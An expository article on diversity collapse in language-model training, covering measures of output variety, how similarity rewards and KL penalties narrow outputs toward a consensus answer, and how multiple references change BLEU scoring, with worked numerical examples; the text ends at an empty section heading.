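# Training language models on tasks with many acceptable answers without narrowing their outputs

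## What are tasks with many acceptable answers, and how is the variety of outputs measured?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token) and writes an answer by randomly drawing one token after another, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This variation is a fault when only one answer is correct, as with "What is 17 times 3?", but most requests, such as those for a translation, a summary, advice or a story, have many answers that a competent judge would accept. Developers commonly train models on such tasks by comparing the output with a single example answer or by giving it a single score. A model trained this way may repeat a few of the acceptable answers and rarely produce the others, which researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse.

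The German sentence *Der Zug kam wegen des Schnees eine Stunde zu spät an* can be translated as "The train arrived an hour late because of the snow", "Because of the snow, the train was an hour late", or "Snow delayed the train by an hour". These translations differ in wording but mean nearly the same thing. Good responses to a request for a short story about a lighthouse keeper can differ far more, in plot, narrator, tone and ending, and there are too many to list.

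A *reference* is an example answer used to judge an output by comparison. The *acceptable set* contains every answer to the prompt that a competent judge would accept. The *target distribution* specifies how often each answer in that set should appear, for example as often as people give it. If 60 translators in 100 would write the "arrived" sentence and two would write "Snow delayed the train by an hour", both sentences belong to the acceptable set, but the first has a much larger share of the target distribution.

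A dataset with one reference per prompt therefore holds one draw from the target. That draw shows that one answer is acceptable, but it gives almost no information about how common the answer is or what the other translators would have written. *What Comes Next?* (2023), a comparison of text generators with human speakers, calls the spread of human answers in one context "production variability" and recommends collecting several references per prompt whenever possible.

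### How training uses examples and scores

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. They then train it further to shape its answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from example answers. For a prompt $x$ and a reference $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the training algorithm lowers the loss

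$$-\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the model's probability for the next token given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reference. The loss falls as the model gives the reference a higher probability.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score outputs. The model writes answers of its own, a scoring function assigns each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical result. It may also be a similarity reward, which rises as the output gets closer to a reference; Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, trained models this way with BLEU, the overlap score explained below. Since a model can drift into strange text that happens to score well, developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model with which this stage of training began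 (the starting model). Training then seeks the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x))$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used an SFT model as the starting model and set $\beta$ to 0.05.

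In preference tuning, the data are judgements of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns them into a reward: developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the judgements, and then run the procedure above on its predictions. For summaries of Reddit posts, Kirk and colleagues trained the reward model on about 64,000 such comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate network. It relies on the fact that the best solution to the penalised objective has the form

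$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This equation relates an answer's reward to the ratio of its probabilities under the trained and starting models, so the algorithm can fit those probabilities directly to the recorded preferences.

### Scoring an output against one reference

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed the best-known measure of closeness to a reference, for use in machine translation. BLEU counts shared n-grams, that is, runs of $n$ consecutive words:

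$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\Big),\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r.\end{cases}$$

The precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, which stops an output from scoring well by repeating one matching word. The brevity penalty BP lowers the score when the output's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$.

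Suppose the reference is "The train arrived an hour late because of the snow". An output that replaces "arrived" with "came" matches 9 of 10 single words, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 4 of 7 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 1/4, and its fourth root, 0.71, is the BLEU score. "Because of the snow, the train was an hour late" matches just as many single words but fewer long runs, and scores 0.42 (ignoring capitals and the comma). "Snow delayed the train by an hour" shares no run of three words with the reference, so $p_3$ and the whole score are zero. Implementations often smooth the counts to avoid such zeros, as Chang and colleagues did, but the three sentences still rank in the same order. A judge would accept all three. Their scores differ because of what one translator happened to write, and BLEU can reduce the differences only when it has more references.

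### Measures of variety

Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, so measuring it starts with several independent answers to the same prompt. As a simple example, a model might answer the lighthouse request four times and produce stories A, A, B and C. The two A stories are identical, and stories with different letters have nothing in common.

*Texygen* (2018), a benchmark for text generators, introduced *Self-BLEU*, which applies BLEU within the set. It scores each output as the candidate, with the remaining outputs as references, and averages the scores. High values mean low diversity. The two copies of A each score 1 and the other stories score 0, so the average is 0.5. The result depends heavily on the maximum n-gram length. One model in *Texygen* has a Self-BLEU of 0.916 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.408 with n-grams of up to five, so a Self-BLEU figure means little unless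 this setting is reported with it.

A simpler count divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. If the stories have equal length and no internal repetition, the example gives 3/4. The weakness of this ratio, known as distinct-n, is that it falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, therefore divided by the number of different tokens to expect from random draws. With $N$ different tokens among $C$ in total and a vocabulary of size $V$, the *expectation-adjusted distinct* score is

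$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

For 40,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,522, the denominator is about 22,300 instead of 40,000. Across ten dialogue systems, the correction raised the score's rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. The correction assumes that all words are equally likely, which isn't true of any language. On Twitter data, the corrected score still fell with length.

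Measures of meaning compare texts using the output of another neural network instead of n-grams. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the *mean pairwise embedding distance* is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. In the example, one of the six pairs has similarity 1 and the other five average 0, so the distance is 5/6, or about 0.83.

*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses contradiction to measure diversity instead. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses a version in which a pair's similarity is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, and the diversity score is one minus the average similarity across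 pairs. A set of paraphrases scores near 0, unrelated claims near 1, and claims that conflict with one another above 1. For a contested question, this score is closer to what matters than distance between vectors is, although a model that contradicts itself by mistake also scores high.

Averages over pairs have a drawback: they flatten out. With two equally common unrelated answers, two random draws differ half the time; with four, 75% of the time; with eight, 87.5%. The *Vendi score*, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, gives 2, 4 and 8 for these cases, because it estimates an effective number of different outputs. To compute it, one writes the similarities of all $n$ outputs into an $n\times n$ matrix, divides by $n$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and takes

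$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

For the outputs A, A, B and C, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and the score is 2.83, slightly below the 3 that three different outputs would get.

*Collision probability* is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define it as the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers. For long texts, which almost never match word for word, they use the expected similarity between two answers instead. A model that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each has a collision probability of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.375. The inverse, 2.67, is also an effective number of answers. It is lower than the Vendi score because squaring puts more weight on the most common answer.

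| Measure | A, A, B, C | Four unrelated outputs | More variety means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0.50 | 0 | lower |
| Share of different n-grams | 0.75 | 1 | higher |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.83 | 1 | higher |
| NLI diversity, no contradictions | 0.83 | 1 | higher |
| Vendi score | 2.83 | 4 | higher |
| Collision probability | 0.375 | 0.25 | lower |

The last row treats the observed shares as the model's true probabilities. This is crude with only four samples, because it counts each output as colliding with itself. Comparing only separate outputs gives one collision among six pairs. The two estimates converge as the sample grows.

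### Wording and content, within and across prompts

The three translations of the train sentence differ in wording but agree in content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tests whether measures of variety can detect differences in content. Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to answer a prompt with five responses that differed as much as possible in content, and then to rephrase one of those responses five times. A useful measure of content should distinguish the two sets. For replies to online comments, the best cut-off on distinct-n sorted 67% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, while embedding distance reached 79% and human ratings 81%. For story endings, distinct-n reached 77%, embedding distance 90% and human ratings 95%. When the researchers instead varied the sampling temperature, a setting that makes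 unlikely tokens more or less probable, distinct-n tracked the change better than human ratings did. They interpret this to mean that temperature mostly alters form.

A study that reports only n-gram measures can miss a loss of variety in content. Phrasing can even become more varied while content becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues found tuned models whose stories used more varied phrasing than the base model's but had embeddings that were closer together.

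Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. To measure diversity within a prompt, they scored each group of 16 and averaged the scores. To measure diversity across prompts, they took one output per prompt and scored those 500 together. A model that gives the same story every time it receives a particular prompt, but a different story for each prompt, has no diversity within a prompt and plenty across prompts. Comparing outputs across prompts can also show that a model ends every answer with the same moral. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) also compares outputs from different models given the same prompt, which matters when people consult different systems to get independent ideas. Some papers, including *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés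 Arias, 2026), use "diversity" to mean the absence of repeated phrases within one text. Here, output diversity means variation among independent answers to the same prompt unless the text specifies otherwise.

### Why more variety is not always better

Wrong answers add to measured variety, so part of any measured loss may just be the removal of errors. For example, if a model attempts an arithmetic problem 16 times, giving the right number eight times and eight different wrong numbers, the effective number of answers, by inverse collision probability, is about 3.6. If training removes every error, it drops to 1, although no acceptable answer has disappeared. To separate out this harmless loss, Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance on tasks with checkable answers, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones, and treated only the fall among correct outputs as real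 narrowing. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) also discards incorrect solutions first, and keeps only problems that every compared method solved in at least three of five attempts. Open-ended tasks have no such check, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts variety only among outputs above a quality threshold. The result then depends on the threshold and on who or what judges quality.

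Maximum variety would be a poor goal even among acceptable answers. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that a random collection of sentences can look diverse in both form and content. A translation system that used every acceptable rendering equally often would produce strained sentences as frequently as natural ones. The sensible yardstick is the target distribution, and Skobelev and colleagues express the comparison as a *collision ratio*:

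$$R=\frac{\text{collision probability of the model}}{\text{collision probability of the target}}.$$

A value of $R$ above 1 means that the model's answers coincide more often than they should, and a value below 1 means that they vary too much. If people choose equally among four answers, the model with shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter has $R=1.5$, so its outputs are too narrow. If 70% of people give A, 20% B and 10% C, the target's collision probability is 0.54 and the same outputs have $R=0.69$, so they are too varied.

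A model can have a ratio of 1 without matching the target. Swapping the shares of A and C leaves the collision probability at 0.375 but changes which answer is most common. On a question about values, the model could then present a minority view as the usual one. Checking for this requires measuring the frequency of each answer as well as the overall spread.

It also requires enough human answers to estimate the target, but many datasets have only one per prompt. Studies of tuned models often compare them with the base model instead. This measures how much training has changed the model, but a fall in diversity may bring the model closer to human behaviour if it started out more varied than people. The generators in *What Comes Next?* varied more than people in story writing, though less than people in translation.

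## Does rewarding closeness to a single reference narrow the outputs in principle?

Developers can use the same reference as a training example in SFT or as the standard of comparison for a similarity reward. Both are forms of imitation, but the optimal model under SFT, given enough data, produces each answer as often as people do, whereas the optimal model under a similarity reward usually gives the same answer every time.

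A made-up example with three acceptable answers makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose that 50% of people respond to a prompt with A, 30% with B and 20% with C, and that a similarity measure gives these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

B lies between A and C. For example, the lighthouse keeper might be rescued in story A, survive but lose his sight in story B, and drown in story C.

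### Log-likelihood is highest at the target

The relevant theory comes from forecasting. A forecaster states a probability for each possible outcome, one outcome occurs, and a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect no higher score than the one they get by stating the distribution they believe in. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement has a lower expected score. Write $S(P,y)$ for the score of forecast $P$ when $y$ occurs, and $S(P,Q)$ for its average when outcomes follow the distribution $Q$. A strictly proper rule then satisfies

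$$S(Q,Q)>S(P,Q)\quad\text{for every }P\neq Q.$$

For a language model, $P$ is the model's distribution over answers, $Q$ is the target distribution and $y$ is the reference. The SFT loss is the negative of the logarithmic score $\log P(y)$, which is strictly proper. In the example, a model that matches the target has an expected score of $0.5\log0.5+0.3\log0.3+0.2\log0.2=-1.03$. A model that gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each has an expected score of $-1.68$. A model that always gives B has an expected score of minus infinity, because it assigns zero probability to A and C, which make up 70% of the references. The expected score always falls short of the best possible by $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which is zero only if the model matches the target.

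The logarithmic score needs only the probability of the reference, while most other strictly proper rules need the probabilities of all possible answers, which nobody can compute for text. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule that needs just the reference's probability, apart from rescaled and shifted versions of itself, and say this is why language modelling has relied on it. The logarithmic score is also a sum over tokens, so a model that predicts the right next-token distribution after every possible beginning also has the right distribution over whole answers.

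This result holds only if the references are fair draws from the target distribution, because SFT matches whatever distribution the references come from. If an editor discards every story with a sad ending from the references, the optimal model never writes one.

The model must also generalise across prompts. When a prompt has a single reference, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. A large network can reach this result by memorising the pairs if it sees them often enough. Using the same parameters for all prompts works against memorising. Among 1,000 similar requests, about 500 will have a reference like A, 300 one like B and 200 one like C. As long as the network can't predict from the request which kind of reference goes with it, the loss is lowest when it gives each kind a probability equal to its share. Gneiting and Raftery's argument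 that the best-scoring parameters approach the true ones assumes that the number of observations keeps growing, and another pass over the same dataset adds none. How soon memorising begins is an empirical question, which the experiments on real datasets address later.

### A similarity reward is highest at the consensus answer

With a similarity reward, what matters about an answer is its average similarity to the references that people write. For A this is $0.5\times1+0.3\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.78$. The same sum gives 0.82 for B and 0.48 for C. If the model gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its expected reward is

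$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y),\qquad r(y)=\sum_{y'}q(y')\,s(y,y'),$$

where $q$ is the target distribution and $s$ the similarity. A model that matches the target earns $0.5\times0.78+0.3\times0.82+0.2\times0.48=0.732$. A model that always gives B earns 0.82.

No mixture of answers can have a higher expected reward than always giving B, because the expected reward is a weighted average of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.48, and an average can't exceed its largest element. The expected reward is also linear in the model's probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from A to B adds 0.0004 whether the model gives B 30% or 95% of the time. The model with shares of 10%, 80% and 10% has an expected reward of 0.782, which is higher than that of the model that matches the target. The same shift towards B lowered the log score from $-1.03$ to $-1.68$.

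B is the consensus answer, the one with the highest average similarity to answers drawn from the target distribution. It scores highest even though A is far more common, because B is fairly similar to any reference that might be drawn. Which answer scores highest depends on the similarity measure. If only an exact match counted, each of the three answers would have an expected reward equal to its share of the target distribution. Always giving A would then be optimal, with an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.38 for giving answers in the target proportions.

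The consensus answer may even be one that nobody gives. Suppose D, a blend of the three stories, has similarities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.55 to A, B and C. It earns a reward of about 0.85, more than any of the three, although its target share is zero. For a story, the result would be a bland average of the usual plots, and on a contested question it could be a compromise that no side holds.

If the model memorises the reference for each prompt, the similarity reward also leads to a single answer, because repeating the reference earns the maximum reward of 1. SFT therefore narrows the outputs when the model memorises, while a similarity reward narrows them whether the model memorises or generalises. These conclusions apply at the optimum, but training usually stops well short of it, and the model may have lost little variety by then.

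### More references help only if the scoring changes

If developers collect ten references for each prompt and average the ten similarities, the reward becomes less noisy because it depends less on what one person happened to write, but its expected value stays the same. A still earns 0.78 on average, B 0.82 and C 0.48, so always giving B is still optimal. B also remains optimal if developers use each distinct answer once, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. A then averages 0.67, B 0.80 and C 0.60.

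Scoring an output by its closest reference does change the optimum. If A, B and C are all among the references, each scores 1, so every mixture of the three earns the same reward. This includes the target distribution and a model that only ever gives A. Best-match scoring therefore allows variety but doesn't reward it, and which of the tied mixtures training produces depends on other factors.

The tie also requires a complete set of references. With references drawn at random from people's answers, the rare answer is often missing:

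| Scoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference, or the average over any number | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Best match among two | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Best match among ten | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Best match, every answer present | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two references, C is absent from 64% of the pairs, and the optimum changes from always producing B to always producing A. With ten references, the reward for C is still about 0.04 lower than for A. How much this small gap affects the outputs depends on the strength of the KL penalty, as the calculations below show.

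### Subtracting the similarity among the model's own outputs

A different correction works even with one reference per prompt. Let the model write two independent answers, $x$ and $x'$, and score it by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[s(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[s(x,x')].$$

The first term is twice the similarity to the reference, and the second is the similarity of the model's outputs to one another. A model that always gives B scores $2\times0.82-1=0.64$, where the second term is 1 because its outputs are identical. A model that matches the target scores $2\times0.732-0.732=0.732$, the highest possible value. This is a *kernel score*. Gruber and Buettner (2023) write it with the signs reversed, as a loss, in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*. They note that one sample from the target is enough to compute it, which suits datasets with one answer per question. The computation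 also needs at least two samples from the model.

The factor of 2 is essential. It allows one to complete the square, with $\langle P,Q\rangle$ for the average similarity between a draw from $P$ and a draw from $Q$:

$$2\langle P,Q\rangle-\langle P,P\rangle=\langle Q,Q\rangle-\langle P-Q,\,P-Q\rangle.$$

The last term is a squared distance between the model and the target, so the score is highest when the model matches the target. If developers subtracted the self-similarity from the plain reward without doubling the reward, the best model in the example would give A 59% of the time, C 41% and B never. B resembles both of the others, so using it makes the outputs more alike. A bonus for variety with the wrong weight can therefore eliminate an answer that 30% of people give.

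The squared distance must not become negative, which restricts the choice of similarity measure. Gruber and Buettner require a positive semi-definite kernel, a symmetric measure for which $\sum_{i,j}a_i\,s(y_i,y_j)\,a_j$ is at least zero for any answers $y_i$ and any numbers $a_i$. Cosine similarity between embedding vectors satisfies this. For the target to be the only optimum, the sum must be positive whenever some $a_i$ is nonzero, as it is for the three answers above. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the general conditions. If an embedding model maps two paraphrases to the same vector, any division of probability between them scores equally well. That may be acceptable to someone who cares only about content.

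Measures that fail the test can still favor the consensus answer. Suppose B had a similarity of 0.9 to both A and C, while A and C had nothing in common, and suppose people gave A half the time and C the other half. A model that matched this distribution would score 0.5, but a model that always gave B would score $2\times0.9-1=0.8$, even after the subtraction. BLEU isn't guaranteed to avoid this problem. It isn't even symmetric, since its brevity penalty applies only to the output.

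If only exact matches count as similar, the kernel score becomes $2P(y)-\sum_i P(y_i)^2$. This is the Brier score, an old measure for forecasts and one of the strictly proper rules that Shao and colleagues adapted to language models. A related rule uses distances in place of similarities. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, built a model that predicts a vector standing for several tokens at once. No list of possible vectors exists, so the model has no probabilities to put into a log-likelihood. They trained it instead with the *energy score*,

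$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x'-x''\|^{\alpha}-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^{\alpha},$$

which is strictly proper for $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. Here $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ are independent draws from the model. The first term rises as the draws spread out, and the second rises towards zero as they approach the observed vector. The method applies the score to short chunks of text. Applying the same idea to whole answers is the basis of some of the reward corrections discussed later.

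### What a KL penalty changes

Similarity rewards seldom act alone. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the one on which DPO relies, proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The constant of proportionality cancels when one compares two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Assume the best case, in which the starting model already matches the target. With the single-reference rewards of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.48, the optimum for different values of $\beta$ is:

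| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 52% | 33% | 15% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 47% | 1% | 1.29 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 97% | about 0 | 2.48 |

At $\beta=0.1$, C has fallen from one answer in five to one in a hundred. The penalty still seems effective if we look only at the most common answer, which remains A, and the collision ratio, which is only moderately above 1. Below $\beta\approx0.078$, B becomes more common than A, and at 0.01 almost every answer is B.

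In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive two consequences from the ratio above. One is that when two answers are equally likely under the starting model, a difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With $\beta=0.001$, which they call a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, has the same weakness when it replaces the KL penalty.

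The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward because only the quotient $r/\beta$ enters the formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Kirk and colleagues' value of 0.05 lies between the last two rows of the table, but they used it with a reward model, whose scores can have a very different spread from a similarity between 0 and 1.

The other consequence is that two answers with equal rewards keep exactly the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$, because the exponential is then 1. If the starting model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum, even with a weaker penalty.

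GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. That goal makes sense in a search for drug molecules or mathematical proofs, where a rare solution may be the valuable one. When the aim is to match how often people give each answer, rare answers should stay rare, and equal rewards preserve the proportions of a starting model that already has them right. But if the starting model is too narrow, giving A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, equal rewards leave those proportions unchanged and the KL penalty holds the model to them.

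Researchers often attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL term. By a common rule of thumb, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, the reverse KL, makes a model $\pi$ concentrate on one peak of a distribution $p$, while minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, the forward KL, makes it cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit $p$, such as a single bell curve that has to cover two peaks. A flexible model can reach $p$ by either route, so what matters is the shape of the optimum that the reward and the penalty define together. Turning the penalty round, to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, changes that shape to

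$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$, which is larger than every reward, makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example this is gentler on C. At $\beta=0.1$ the optimum is 48% A, 47% B and 5% C. At $\beta=0.01$, B still takes 88%.

### Full support is a weak guarantee

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, with a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. An exponential is never zero, so if the starting model gives every answer some probability (known as full support), the optimum does too. The paper concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

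The mathematics is correct and consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, since both rest on the same optimum. The disagreement is over what counts as collapse. At $\beta=0.01$, the probability of C in the example is about $10^{-15}$, which is positive, as the proof requires, but a system that wrote a million answers a second would produce C only about once every 29 years. In practice, no measure of variety based on samples would detect it.

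The formula does yield a stronger statement if one keeps track of the sizes. Since no answer earns more than the maximum reward $r_{\max}$,

$$\pi^*(y)\;\ge\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{\max}-r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

C's reward is 0.34 lower than B's, so a penalty of $\beta=0.49$ or more guarantees that C keeps at least half its original share. At $\beta=0.49$, the optimum has an expected reward of 0.759, which is less than a third of the possible gain from 0.732 to 0.82. A weaker penalty allows a higher expected reward but reduces C's share further. This trade-off exists because the similarity reward gives C a lower score for being less typical, even though C is not a worse answer.

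### Equal rewards still allow narrowing during training

The conflict disappears if every acceptable answer earns the same reward. Best-match scoring rewards them equally when the set of references is complete, as do the binary rewards common in mathematics and programming, where a program gives 1 to a correct output and 0 to a wrong one. Yet models trained on binary rewards also lose variety, and several papers from 2026 try to explain why.

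Expected reward is linear in the output probabilities, so without an entropy term or other penalty, every mixture of the outputs that tie for the highest reward is optimal. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) blames the objective itself for narrowing, arguing that linearity makes any optimum without an entropy term put all its probability on a single correct output. This goes too far, because linearity guarantees only that some optimum does so. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) is more accurate in saying that without a penalty there are infinitely many optima and the objective gives no reason to choose one over another.

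A KL penalty breaks the tie, because as $\beta$ approaches zero, Dymetman shows, the optimum approaches the *filtered model*, which is the starting model with its wrong outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Suppose a starting model gives A 30% of the time, B 18%, C 12% and wrong answers 40%. Filtering produces 50%, 30% and 20%. Lowering $\beta$ with a binary reward therefore leads to the target shares, as long as the starting model had its correct answers in the right proportions, whereas with the similarity reward it made the optimum shrink to B. In principle, then, a binary reward with a weak KL penalty needn't narrow the correct answers.

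The path that training takes is another matter. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer, trained to maximise the expected reward alone, which they call the expected return. They show that the ratio of two answers' probabilities changes over time as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j,$$

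where $a_i$, the advantage, is the reward of answer $i$ minus the model's current average reward. The factor $p_i$ is there because the algorithm learns from the model's own outputs. An answer that the model gives more often appears in more updates. If A and B are both correct and the model still makes mistakes, the two have the same positive advantage, and the more common one grows faster.

This effect can be large. For the starting model with 40% wrong answers, the equation shows that by the time 99% of outputs are correct, A's share of the correct answers has risen from 50% to 76%, while B's has fallen to 16% and C's to 8%. At 99.9% correct, A's share is 90%. All three answers earned the same reward, but A started ahead, and removing errors widened its lead.

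Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards. But under their equation, if every output earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and no ratio changes. The drift requires wrong or inferior answers for the model to move away from, and it slows as they disappear. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the ratios back towards those of the starting model. Sinha and colleagues reply that the penalty only opposes the drift and needs careful tuning.

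They also ran an experiment in a grid world, where the model moves step by step to one of two end points with the same reward. Thirty-five routes lead to one end point and seven to the other. They trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples a group of outputs and compares each reward with the group's average, and added an entropy bonus. The model found both end points early, but by the end of training nearly all its runs went to the one with 35 routes. Text has a similar structure if we treat wordings as routes and contents as end points. A plot that the model can phrase in many ways starts with an advantage over an equally good plot that it can phrase in only a few.

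Dymetman also points out that the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Giving one correct answer every time is easy, because the network only has to learn which token comes next at each position. To reproduce all the correct answers in their original proportions, it has to get the probabilities right at every point where those answers diverge. If it can't, a weak penalty lets a small gain in correctness outweigh a large loss of variety. The direction of the KL term matters in this case because no training method can get the model to the optimum. Dymetman recommends the forward KL from the filtered model to the trained one, which penalises the trained model for leaving out correct answers.

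His example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't compare the last token with the first. At $\beta=0.2$, it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At $\beta=0.1$, it gave 97% to 000 alone, and at $\beta=0.01$, more than 99%.

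The model's limits explain only part of this narrowing. It does face a trade-off between variety and correctness. The version that best covers the filtered model, as measured by forward KL, produces correct sequences only 39% of the time. But this trade-off can't explain the last step, from three sequences to one. A model that gave 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions would be just as correct as one that always gave 000, and closer to the starting model, so it would score higher on the penalised objective. Gradient ascent failed to find it. Dymetman reports the same kind of failure in a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly. When the penalty was weak from the start, the strong early push towards correctness drove the model to a single answer. Training first with a moderate penalty and then continuing with a weaker one substantially reduced the collapse.

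## What did machine translation learn from using several references?

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to accept several references because competent translators choose different words and word orders. BLEU counts an n-gram in the output as a match if any reference contains it, up to the highest number of times it occurs in a single reference. If one reference has "the" twice and another has it once, BLEU counts at most two matches for "the". The brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output.

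In the earlier example, "Snow delayed the train by an hour" scored zero against "The train arrived an hour late because of the snow". Suppose a second translator wrote "Snow delayed the train by sixty minutes". The matches are then:

| References | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 5/7 | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| Second only | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.61 |
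| Both | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.71 |

The score is higher with both references than with either alone, because "an hour" matches the first and most of the rest matches the second.

Researchers compare a metric's rankings with those of human raters to test whether it has improved overall, since a fairer score for one sentence doesn't prove that. Most of the data come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where teams translate the same test set and people rate the results.

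### Paraphrased references and translationese

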